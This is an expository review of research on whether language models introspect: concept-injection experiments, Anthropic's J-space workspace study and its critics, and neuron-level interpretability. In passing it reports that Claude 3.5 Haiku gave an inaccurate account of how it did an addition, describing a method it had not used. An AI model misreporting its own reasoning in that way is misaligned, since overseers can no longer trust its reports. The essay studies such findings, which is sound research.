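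Some of this information affected the model's answer when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document to the prompt. The document explained how a model could access its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, but without one it was still only 0.8%. A document that only encouraged the model to say "yes" would have raised both figures.

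The effect of such documents is hard to predict. The same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The original model was most accurate, at 84%, when the prompt combined a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" with a page of meaningless filler text.

The researchers also tested whether the model's activations showed which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of the concepts in shuffled order and examined the probabilities of the digits. In the best condition, they could identify "programming" from the layer they examined 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise would not produce such a pattern. But the model may have picked out the concept from the trace the injection left, without representing that anything had happened to it.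 Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it.

People can read information in these hidden signals that the model barely uses in its report, so someone who judged the model only by its answers would miss it. But a "yes" that researchers find with the logit lens is not yet monitoring, because nothing shows that the model's later processing uses it for anything except the answer that it then suppresses.

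### A general shift towards "yes"

The simplest objection is that an injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. According to Zou and colleagues, Ely Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that this shift explains part of models' apparent success when they are asked only whether something changed. Macar and colleagues report that Victor Godet found a similar effect in Mistral-22B, where injections shifted answers toward "yes" about as much when he asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when he asked about injections.

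Lindsey had tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost no change on clear factual questions. But on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, "yes" became up to 25.8 percentage points more likely. In several conditions, the increase was larger than for the question about injections.

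Lederman and Mahowald used controls that were more like the original question. They asked whether the researcher had injected a *different* model, and at many layers "yes" was just as common. Even at layers where this problem was small, Qwen sometimes accepted strange claims after an injection. In one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection, so a bias toward "yes" does not fully explain its answers at those layers, but the raw detection rates clearly overstate its ability to detect injections.

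Tasks without yes-or-no answers avoid this problem. Hahami's group found that models could still succeed at a harder task with ten sentences, and Godet found above-chance detection when the answer was not "yes" or "no". Zou and colleagues' task also avoids the problem, because a general push towards agreement cannot help a model identify which word the researchers altered.

### Unusual states and altered states

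Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a model that could recognise only unusual states would do just as well as one that recognised tampering.

To separate the two, the researchers added trials with a "gaslight" prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, without changing its activations. When the only possible answers were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third answer, for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that there had been an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

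Another result also suggests that models can identify little about the kind of interference that has occurred. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told their model that they had retrained its weights instead of altering its activations, it detected the change about equally well.

This is a good reason not to say that models detect tampering as such, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to monitor their own states. A gaslight prompt also changes a model's activations, and may leave it in a state much like the one an injection causes. A dizzy person may not know whether the cause is an illness or a fairground ride, but she is still right about how she feels. Singh and colleagues similarly concede that a real monitor could represent a state without knowing where it came from.

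But a model could also label a gaslight trial as an injection simply because the prompt is strange, without using any representation of its own state. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could do so by comparing strange prompts that barely change how the model then processes the question with ordinary-looking prompts that change it a lot. If the model's reports tracked the changes in processing, they would depend on more than how odd the text looked.

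Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change through an internal route and does not directly translate that change into an answer. They argue that their gate heads meet the last condition, because a model could contain the position of the injection and still not report it. This shows that a further step controls the report, but a step that passes or blocks information need not represent that information, so Singh and colleagues would still ask what the gate heads represent.

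### A year of replications

In December 2026, Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, reviewed a year of this research. In *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), he repeats earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tests how far the results can be explained without introspection. He also examines how models' accurate reports relate to their tendency to deny having mental states.

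He calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors generally undermine the case for introspection. He still considers the question open, because only developers can access the activations of the most plausible candidates for introspection. Similar behaviour in open models can be explained in other ways, so he thinks those developers now have to show that their own models are different.

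Shiller's conclusion rests partly on his view that nobody should assume, without evidence, that current training leads to introspection. Macar and colleagues' work makes that outcome somewhat more plausible, because ordinary preference training produced a circuit that distinguishes injections from normal runs. But if introspection requires a state that represents the model's own processing, it still has to be demonstrated, because nobody has shown that their circuit contains such a state.

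### What models do after detecting a change

In most of these experiments, a model only answers a question about the injection, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is at best monitoring without control. Training a model to detect injections does not necessarily give it control either. Macar and colleagues report that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, but Zou and colleagues note that these models did not necessarily resist the influence of injections they detected.

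Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the kind of monitoring a model might use in ordinary work. He set a model's reply to an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to say it had intended the word.

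Opus 4.1 may have compared the word with its earlier activations to decide whether it was responsible for the word, much as the agents that Wu and Xiao trained compared an echo of their last message with the message they had tried to send. This experiment worked best at an earlier layer than the one for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

A simpler explanation is that the injection made "bread" seem relevant to the conversation, as an earlier mention of bread would have, and the model accepted the word because it seemed to fit. Researchers could test this by injecting "bread" into the activations for text that somebody else had written. If the model claimed the word as its own just as readily, it would be judging how well the word fitted the conversation rather than what it had been about to say.

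## Which internal representations a language model can report

A concept vector combines everything that distinguishes a model's activations for one concept from its activations for others, and perhaps only part of it affects what the model says. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic isolated that part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly studying the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a small part of the activations, which they call the J-space, accounts for nearly everything the model could report about the concepts they tested. The model also uses the J-space to reason silently.

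### Global workspace theory

The researchers took their hypotheses from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processes. She can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter.

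Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of this theory, to comment on the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they say that a conscious machine would need both global availability and self-monitoring. Global availability means the system can select information and use it flexibly. Self-monitoring means it gathers information about itself, such as its errors and the limits of its knowledge, and includes this in its reasoning. Self-monitoring is metacognition, but global availability doesn't require it, because a workspace could broadcast the concept of a spider to every other process without containing anything about the system itself.

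### How the Jacobian lens works

To find out which words an activation disposes a model to say, one can change the activation very slightly and see how the final layer changes, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. The full table of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian. In any single text, it reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and whatever the concept happens to be doing in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over a thousand texts:

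*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average covers all the texts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards.

In a simplified example, an activation vector has only two entries. In a story about a storm, raising the first entry by 1 raises the model's score for the word "lightning" by 3, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 4. In a recipe, the effects are +1 and −4. The averages are 2 and 0, so the direction for "lightning" is (2, 0). The second entry has the larger effect in both texts, but its value in the direction is 0 because its effects cancel when averaged.

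The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the averaged matrix to turn an activation vector into a ranked list of words:

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

*W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix the model uses to convert its final activations into a score for every token, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, leaves out *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, so it works less well in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction.

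Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than entries in the activation vector, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to combinations of a few directions, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the combination closest to it. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after allowing for what the same number of random directions would explain.

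The lists make sense only in the middle layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace. In roughly the first third of the model they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to write.

### The part of a concept that the model reports

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens list. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby" instead. This suggests that the J-space influenced the answer and did not only reflect a decision made elsewhere.

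This swap shows that the direction affects the answer, but another direction carrying the same concept might have worked just as well. The central experiment tested this:

1. The researchers asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation vector just before its reply, and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts.
2. They found the combination of 16 J-lens directions that best matched the result. This J-space part typically carried 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.
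3. They treated everything else, about 93% of the variance, as the remainder.
4. They repeated the swap with each part separately, at the same strength.

Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for swapping the direction of the word itself and only 5% for swapping the remainder. That small effect of the remainder might still have depended on the J-space, if later layers had used the remainder to write the concept back into it. To test this, the researchers held the relevant J-space values at what they would have been without the swap, and the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

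They obtained a similar result with concept injection. When they injected nothing but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely guess was "elephant". This looks like the default guess "apple" in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, except that "elephant" had already ranked high in the J-lens list while the model read the question. When they injected a single J-lens direction during the question, the model named that concept in most trials. Injecting only the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well, but the rest of the vector seldom worked, even at several times the strength.

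Because the reply already included the claim that there was a thought, this experiment tests whether the model can identify a thought rather than whether it can detect one. In an informal follow-up, Viswanath reports that a model also denied noticing anything when only the remainder was injected, although a separate decoding tool could identify the concept.

### Holding a concept in mind while writing something else

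A model can also bring a concept into the J-space without mentioning it. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first at several layers, and words such as "thinking" and "focused" ranked high at others. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the ranking, followed by "seven" at later layers. The model wrote the same sentence both times, so its output showed no sign of either task.

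Longer calculations produced the same kind of sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

The citrus result is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to focus on the concept added only a little. Telling it not to think about the concept had almost the same effect as mentioning it, as with people who try not to think of a white bear. But telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out of the J-space much more often. This is better evidence of control, since priming by the word would have put the concept in.

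Instructions also seem to affect the J-space more than the rest of the activations. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the J-lens list. The output of a programming-language probe with any J-space component removed hardly changed, although real Python code changed it a lot. If other models work similarly, this may be one reason why the models tested by Ji-An and colleagues and by Aoki and colleagues had so little control over their activations when they could not choose their words.

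### Using information without naming it

Much of what guides a model's output has no name in the J-space until a task requires one. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage, which called for an adjective next, after two different questions. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens list at any point in the passage. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, the model answered "adjective", and that word appeared in the list at three positions. Passages that required the past tense, a plural or British spelling gave similar results.

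The model's predictions depended on the grammatical property in both cases, so the model had to be sensitive to it. The question only determined whether the property's name entered the J-space. This resembles the step from implicit to explicit knowledge that Karmiloff-Smith described in children, except that in the model it happens within a single task and without any change to the weights.

The researchers also tested whether the language's name in the J-space affects the model's output. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while it processed a question about the passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected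 a French sentence among the Spanish ones, even though its J-space contained "French" for the passage as a whole.

A count of characters behaved in the same way. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens list. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the list at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines.

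To find out what the J-space contributes overall, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so as to disrupt its reasoning rather than just its choice of words. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the directions across most of the workspace layers. It also became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

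Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible. The distinction is partly circular, because they suggest defining an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks those will be. The individual dissociations do not depend on these labels. The model used the language of the passage in every Spanish task, but the swap affected only some of those tasks.

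### Whether a lens defined by words finds anything else

The J-lens looks for directions that make a model say particular words, so it would be unsurprising if those directions influenced what the model said and other directions did not. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops this point into a criticism of the whole study in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026).

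Hoel mainly disputes the link to consciousness. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions about a person's experience with that person's reports. If the theory identifies conscious states with reportable ones, the two can never differ, so no experiment could refute it. He argues that the J-space comes close to this because it measures how strongly an activation affects future words. As further evidence, he points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model would say, already finds much of the same structure.

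Hoel also thinks that most of the other workspace properties follow naturally from reportability. He asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. However, a system could reason with one set of states and report another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether reportable states also take part in reasoning.

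Gurnee and colleagues' best experiments on this use concepts that don't appear in the model's output. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to represent "spider", but its output is "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the output changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

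Swapping the animals took effect at a shallower depth than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The researchers also represented the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split these representations as before. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, even though that part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. The remainder therefore contributes more to reasoning than to reports,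 though mostly through the J-space.

In another experiment, removing a word's direction made the model *more* likely to say the word. The researchers described a trip that clearly took place in France, without naming the country, and asked the model for a country that the description did not fit. With the "France" direction removed from the earlier workspace layers, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. It could still name France when asked which country the description did fit. Removing a direction that only pushed the model towards saying "France" would not have this effect, so the model seems to need the concept of France in order to avoid naming it.

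Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) why a lens based on words might find a language model's working memory. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models, and Anthropic invited his review. When a model reads about a basketball player, it retrieves the concept of basketball before it is clear whether the concept will be needed. Many circuits may use the concept later, so it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction. Sometimes the model uses the concept by outputting the word "basketball". The shared direction therefore tends to line up with the direction for producing the word, even when the model is using the concept for something else.

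On this account, the J-space only approximates the working memory. Nanda doubts that concepts and tokens correspond one to one. For example, a model might use a single direction for twenty-two even if its vocabulary has tokens only for individual digits. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limitation. The lens registers "blackmail" only as "black", the token that begins the word. An experimental version that derives one direction for a whole word can find "blackmail" and other concepts that the original lens misses.

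The experiments therefore show that the lens finds more than impulses to speak, but not that the model's workspace consists entirely of words. The lens starts from the vocabulary, so it cannot find concepts that the vocabulary has no words for. Anthropic suspects that words do have a special place in the workspace, because Claude can act only by producing them.

Hoel's criticism of the workspace's boundaries is more damaging. The study separates the workspace from the final layers because the J-lens list in those layers consists mostly of upcoming output, a judgment Gurnee and colleagues call "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel also cites someone else's preliminary analysis of open models, which did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, however, reports that he reproduced the study's core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B. The two results are compatible, because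 a model could reason with word-linked directions even if those directions emerged and faded gradually.

### Whether J-space directions are symbols

A J-space direction is an explicit representation, because many processes can use it. When researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in the same way across several prompts, the model correctly gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same swap could not have changed all the answers.

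The model's weights are also consistent with this role. In the workspace layers, the next layer's processing amplifies J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads carries these directions from one position to another. With those heads switched off, the model named injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%, but its next-word predictions changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

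Reuse has limits, though. In 192 swaps across four kinds of concept, the expected answer ranked first 76 times. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words failed in all 48. Either the model does calculations with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents those numbers with different directions from the ones for the number words.

The evidence that J-space states are discrete is mixed. The researchers fed the model artificial blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. Early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled close to one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal. Dehaene and Naccache see another possible sign of discreteness in the "spiky" distribution of J-space activations, in which a few are very strong and many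 are weak. They would expect this in a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they think the parallel deserves further study.

But the activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later, so discreteness does not distinguish the J-space from the rest. J-space patterns also vary in strength, unlike a variable name or other symbol in a computer program, which is either replaced or not. When the researchers doubled the strength of the 192 swaps, the number of successes rose from 76 to 101.

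For the argument about reflection, the most important mark of a symbol is that it combines with others according to rules, and nobody has shown that J-space directions do this. The J-lens produces what Gurnee and colleagues call a bag of concepts. A list containing "face", "name", "well" and "badly" could come from the thought that one remembers the face well and the name badly, or from the opposite thought. The model can evidently distinguish such thoughts, since it can answer questions about who did what, so its activations must somehow record which concept has which role. They might bind concepts to roles as Smolensky's codes do, but the J-lens would not detect this.

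The researchers also trained an experimental tool that describes activations in short phrases. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the tool produced a phrase describing the dosage as toxic. The tool assigns one direction to each whole phrase, so this result doesn't show that the model combined separate concepts of "toxic" and "dosage". The direction could be like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A&B", which has no parts even though its label does. To show that the model combines the concepts, researchers would have to change "toxic" to "safe" within such an activation pattern, leave "dosage" alone, and find that the same change worked in phrases about other things.

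J-space directions are reusable, linked to words, and somewhat discrete. They support the view that using information flexibly requires a separate state that many processes can use. The experiments neither found nor required rules for combining such states, so they do not support the further claim that the state must be a symbol.

### Reporting a concept and monitoring one's own processing

A state can be reportable without being metacognitive. When "spider" enters the J-space, it represents an animal. A metarepresentation would represent something about the model's own thinking, such as the fact that it had inferred the spider from a clue. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether J-space patterns represent other representations or are just more accessible than other representations.

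The best candidates for self-monitoring are the words that describe mental activity. "Thinking" and "focused" appeared while the model held citrus fruits in mind, but they may only have represented the instruction to concentrate. The results were more striking when the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

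Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, and Dehaene and Naccache compare it to error monitoring in people. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare with the failures. The instruction alone may prompt words for failure, since people who talk about suppressing a thought often say they failed. A better test would use instructions to treat a concept as irrelevant, which sometimes keep it out of the J-space. If the model monitors its own thoughts, words for failure should appear mainly in trials where the concept enters the J-space.

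In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and wrote the start of its answer so that it appeared to pick the one it usually rejected. "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, much more so than when they made it pick its preferred option or state a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen, whereas after factual errors it almost always corrected itself or stopped. If "BUT" reflects a conflict between the answer and the model's preference, the model monitored its output without using the result to control what it wrote next.

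Suppressing the J-space also makes models' accounts of their own stream of consciousness flatter and more mechanical. But their descriptions of what another person is feeling change in the same way, so the effect is not specific to self-monitoring.

Verbal report is only one sign of monitoring. The rats that waited for water used their confidence without reporting it, and the J-lens would miss a similar signal in a model if that signal had no consistent link to a word. The experiments with line breaks and Spanish passages show that models can use such unnamed information to guide their output. That information is about the text, so it is not metacognitive, but a model could use a signal about its own processing in the same way. For example, it might skip questions it is likely to get wrong. If it still skipped the right ones after researchers suppressed its J-space, it would be monitoring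 itself without word-linked states.

### Whether the workspace carries confidence

If a workspace works as global workspace theory says, there is reason to expect some metacognition in it. Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, argue that its contents should always come with a measure of confidence. The workspace combines information from very different sources, including perception, memory and emotion, and the best way to do this is to give more weight to the more reliable information.

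Suppose a cup seems 10 centimetres away by sight and 14 centimetres away by touch, and sight is three times as reliable. The best estimate is (3 × 10 + 1 × 14) / 4 = 11 centimetres. Without the measures of reliability, the brain could only take the plain average, 12. Conscious reasoning also has to take reliability into account. A man deciding whether to buy a chocolate bar for a nephew with a nut allergy has to consider how sure he is that the bar contains no nuts, and how sure he is that the boy would react to them.

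Shea and Frith think that a representation in the brain can carry a further value for its own reliability. The brain then does not have to represent the content again, as the sentence "I am fairly sure that the cup is 11 centimetres away" does. The added value would make the representation metacognitive without making it a sentence. Shea and Frith distinguish this value from ordinary probabilities about the world. A visual system can represent the probability that some dots are moving left without representing how far to trust its own estimate.

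Some of Shea and Frith's evidence comes from experiments in which people manipulate unrelated items in working memory while doing another task. This makes their confidence a poorer guide to whether they are right, as one would expect if confidence used the same limited workspace. Brain recordings also show a signal about a tenth of a second after a mistake, even when nobody has asked people how confident they are. According to Shea and Frith, the signal appears only if the person consciously saw the stimulus.

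They accept that a workspace could operate without tracking reliability, but it would make worse decisions. Their argument is therefore a reason to look for confidence in the J-space, not proof that it must be there. Dehaene and Naccache likewise call for tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the boundary between what the model knows and doesn't know. The "damn" result is the closest thing to such a test that they cite.

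Confidence could appear in the J-space as words such as "unsure" or "probably". But a list containing "spider", "eight" and "unsure" would not show whether the doubt was about the animal or the number of legs, because the J-lens cannot show which concepts belong together. Shea and Frith's proposal requires each item to have its own confidence.

Each concept's pattern has its own strength, so using strength would avoid this problem. Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept was strongly present, so strength does have consequences. However, it may reflect a concept's relevance rather than its reliability. For example, when a model follows an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, the pattern for "orange" becomes strong even though there is nothing for the model to be confident about.

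Shea and Frith expect the brain to broadcast a single interpretation with a confidence value attached, rather than the whole range of possibilities. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with blended country names, the model does settle on a single country, even when the blend is nearly even. They measured only where its activations lay between the two countries, so its activations could still record, along some other direction, how close the decision was. If they do, and if the model relies less on the country when the blend was close to even, its workspace would carry confidence in Shea and Frith's sense.

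That record may lie outside the J-space. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction that predicted accuracy was at right angles to the one that predicted stated confidence. If Claude is similar, its best information about its own reliability may be in the part of its activations that has little direct influence on its words.

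## How readable the remaining activations are

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in a model's activations. Since 2023, researchers have found readable structure in single neurons and have trained networks to translate whole activation vectors into English, though it is often hard to tell a correct translation from a plausible guess. People who argue about metacognition without symbols usually assume that activations outside the J-space are unreadable, which was reasonable in 2023.

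### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Researchers first tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. A feature is any property the network keeps track of. The four units that held both memory strength and familiarity were polysemantic, since each contributed to both sums. But they were not in superposition, because the two directions were exactly at right angles, and four units can represent up to four directions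 at right angles to one another.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example of how pairs of neurons can represent features. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million. But features that share neurons can interfere with each other. If a cat and a chair are both present, the activity of the three neurons is (2, 1, 1), and a process that checked only neurons 2 and 3 would wrongly register bread. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once.

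A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a separate network that turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector from a dictionary *D*, which contains one direction per feature:

*f* = max(0, *Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df*

Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>

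The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. In the example, the dictionary contains (1, 1, 0) for cat, (1, 0, 1) for chair and (0, 1, 1) for bread. Only cat plus chair gives (2, 1, 1), so bread is no longer wrongly detected. But with a fourth neuron there are six pairs of neurons, and three different combinations of two features give (1, 1, 1, 1), so the pattern alone doesn't show which combination is right.

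*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method could extract interpretable features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related method.

A feature can be interpretable even if the model never learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A label that makes sense to a person is therefore weak evidence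 that the model learned the feature until researchers have compared it with what the same method finds in a random network.

### Whether single neurons have readable jobs

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the current activation vector, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation vector. Researchers can therefore study both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds when it fires.

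In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

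His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In the 2023 results of a project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

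Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on judgment. Cammarata says it changes with how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one thing or three. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the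 best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them work together.

Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Using only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This test was easier than it sounds, because the comparison passages were random text, and even a vague description would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

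They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the number of neurons left to explain may still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error for 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

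The weak activations could be important even if switching them off raises average error only slightly. Doing so might disrupt a model's confidence with little effect on its predictions, just as silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted how long the rats waited but not their choices.

In work at Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, and tested its interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their contributions to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for text about a password-cracking program and for text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires had missed this connection.

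In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If these findings hold, the knowledge is distributed across many neurons and people can still read it.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the contributions with the J-lens, which expresses everything as words. If a neuron contributed something that no word describes, such as a small adjustment to the model's certainty, it could look meaningless or seem to represent the closest word. Shone and Dunlap also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that single neurons were generally worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to detect it. The classifiers must have used information that the readable neurons did not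 capture individually.

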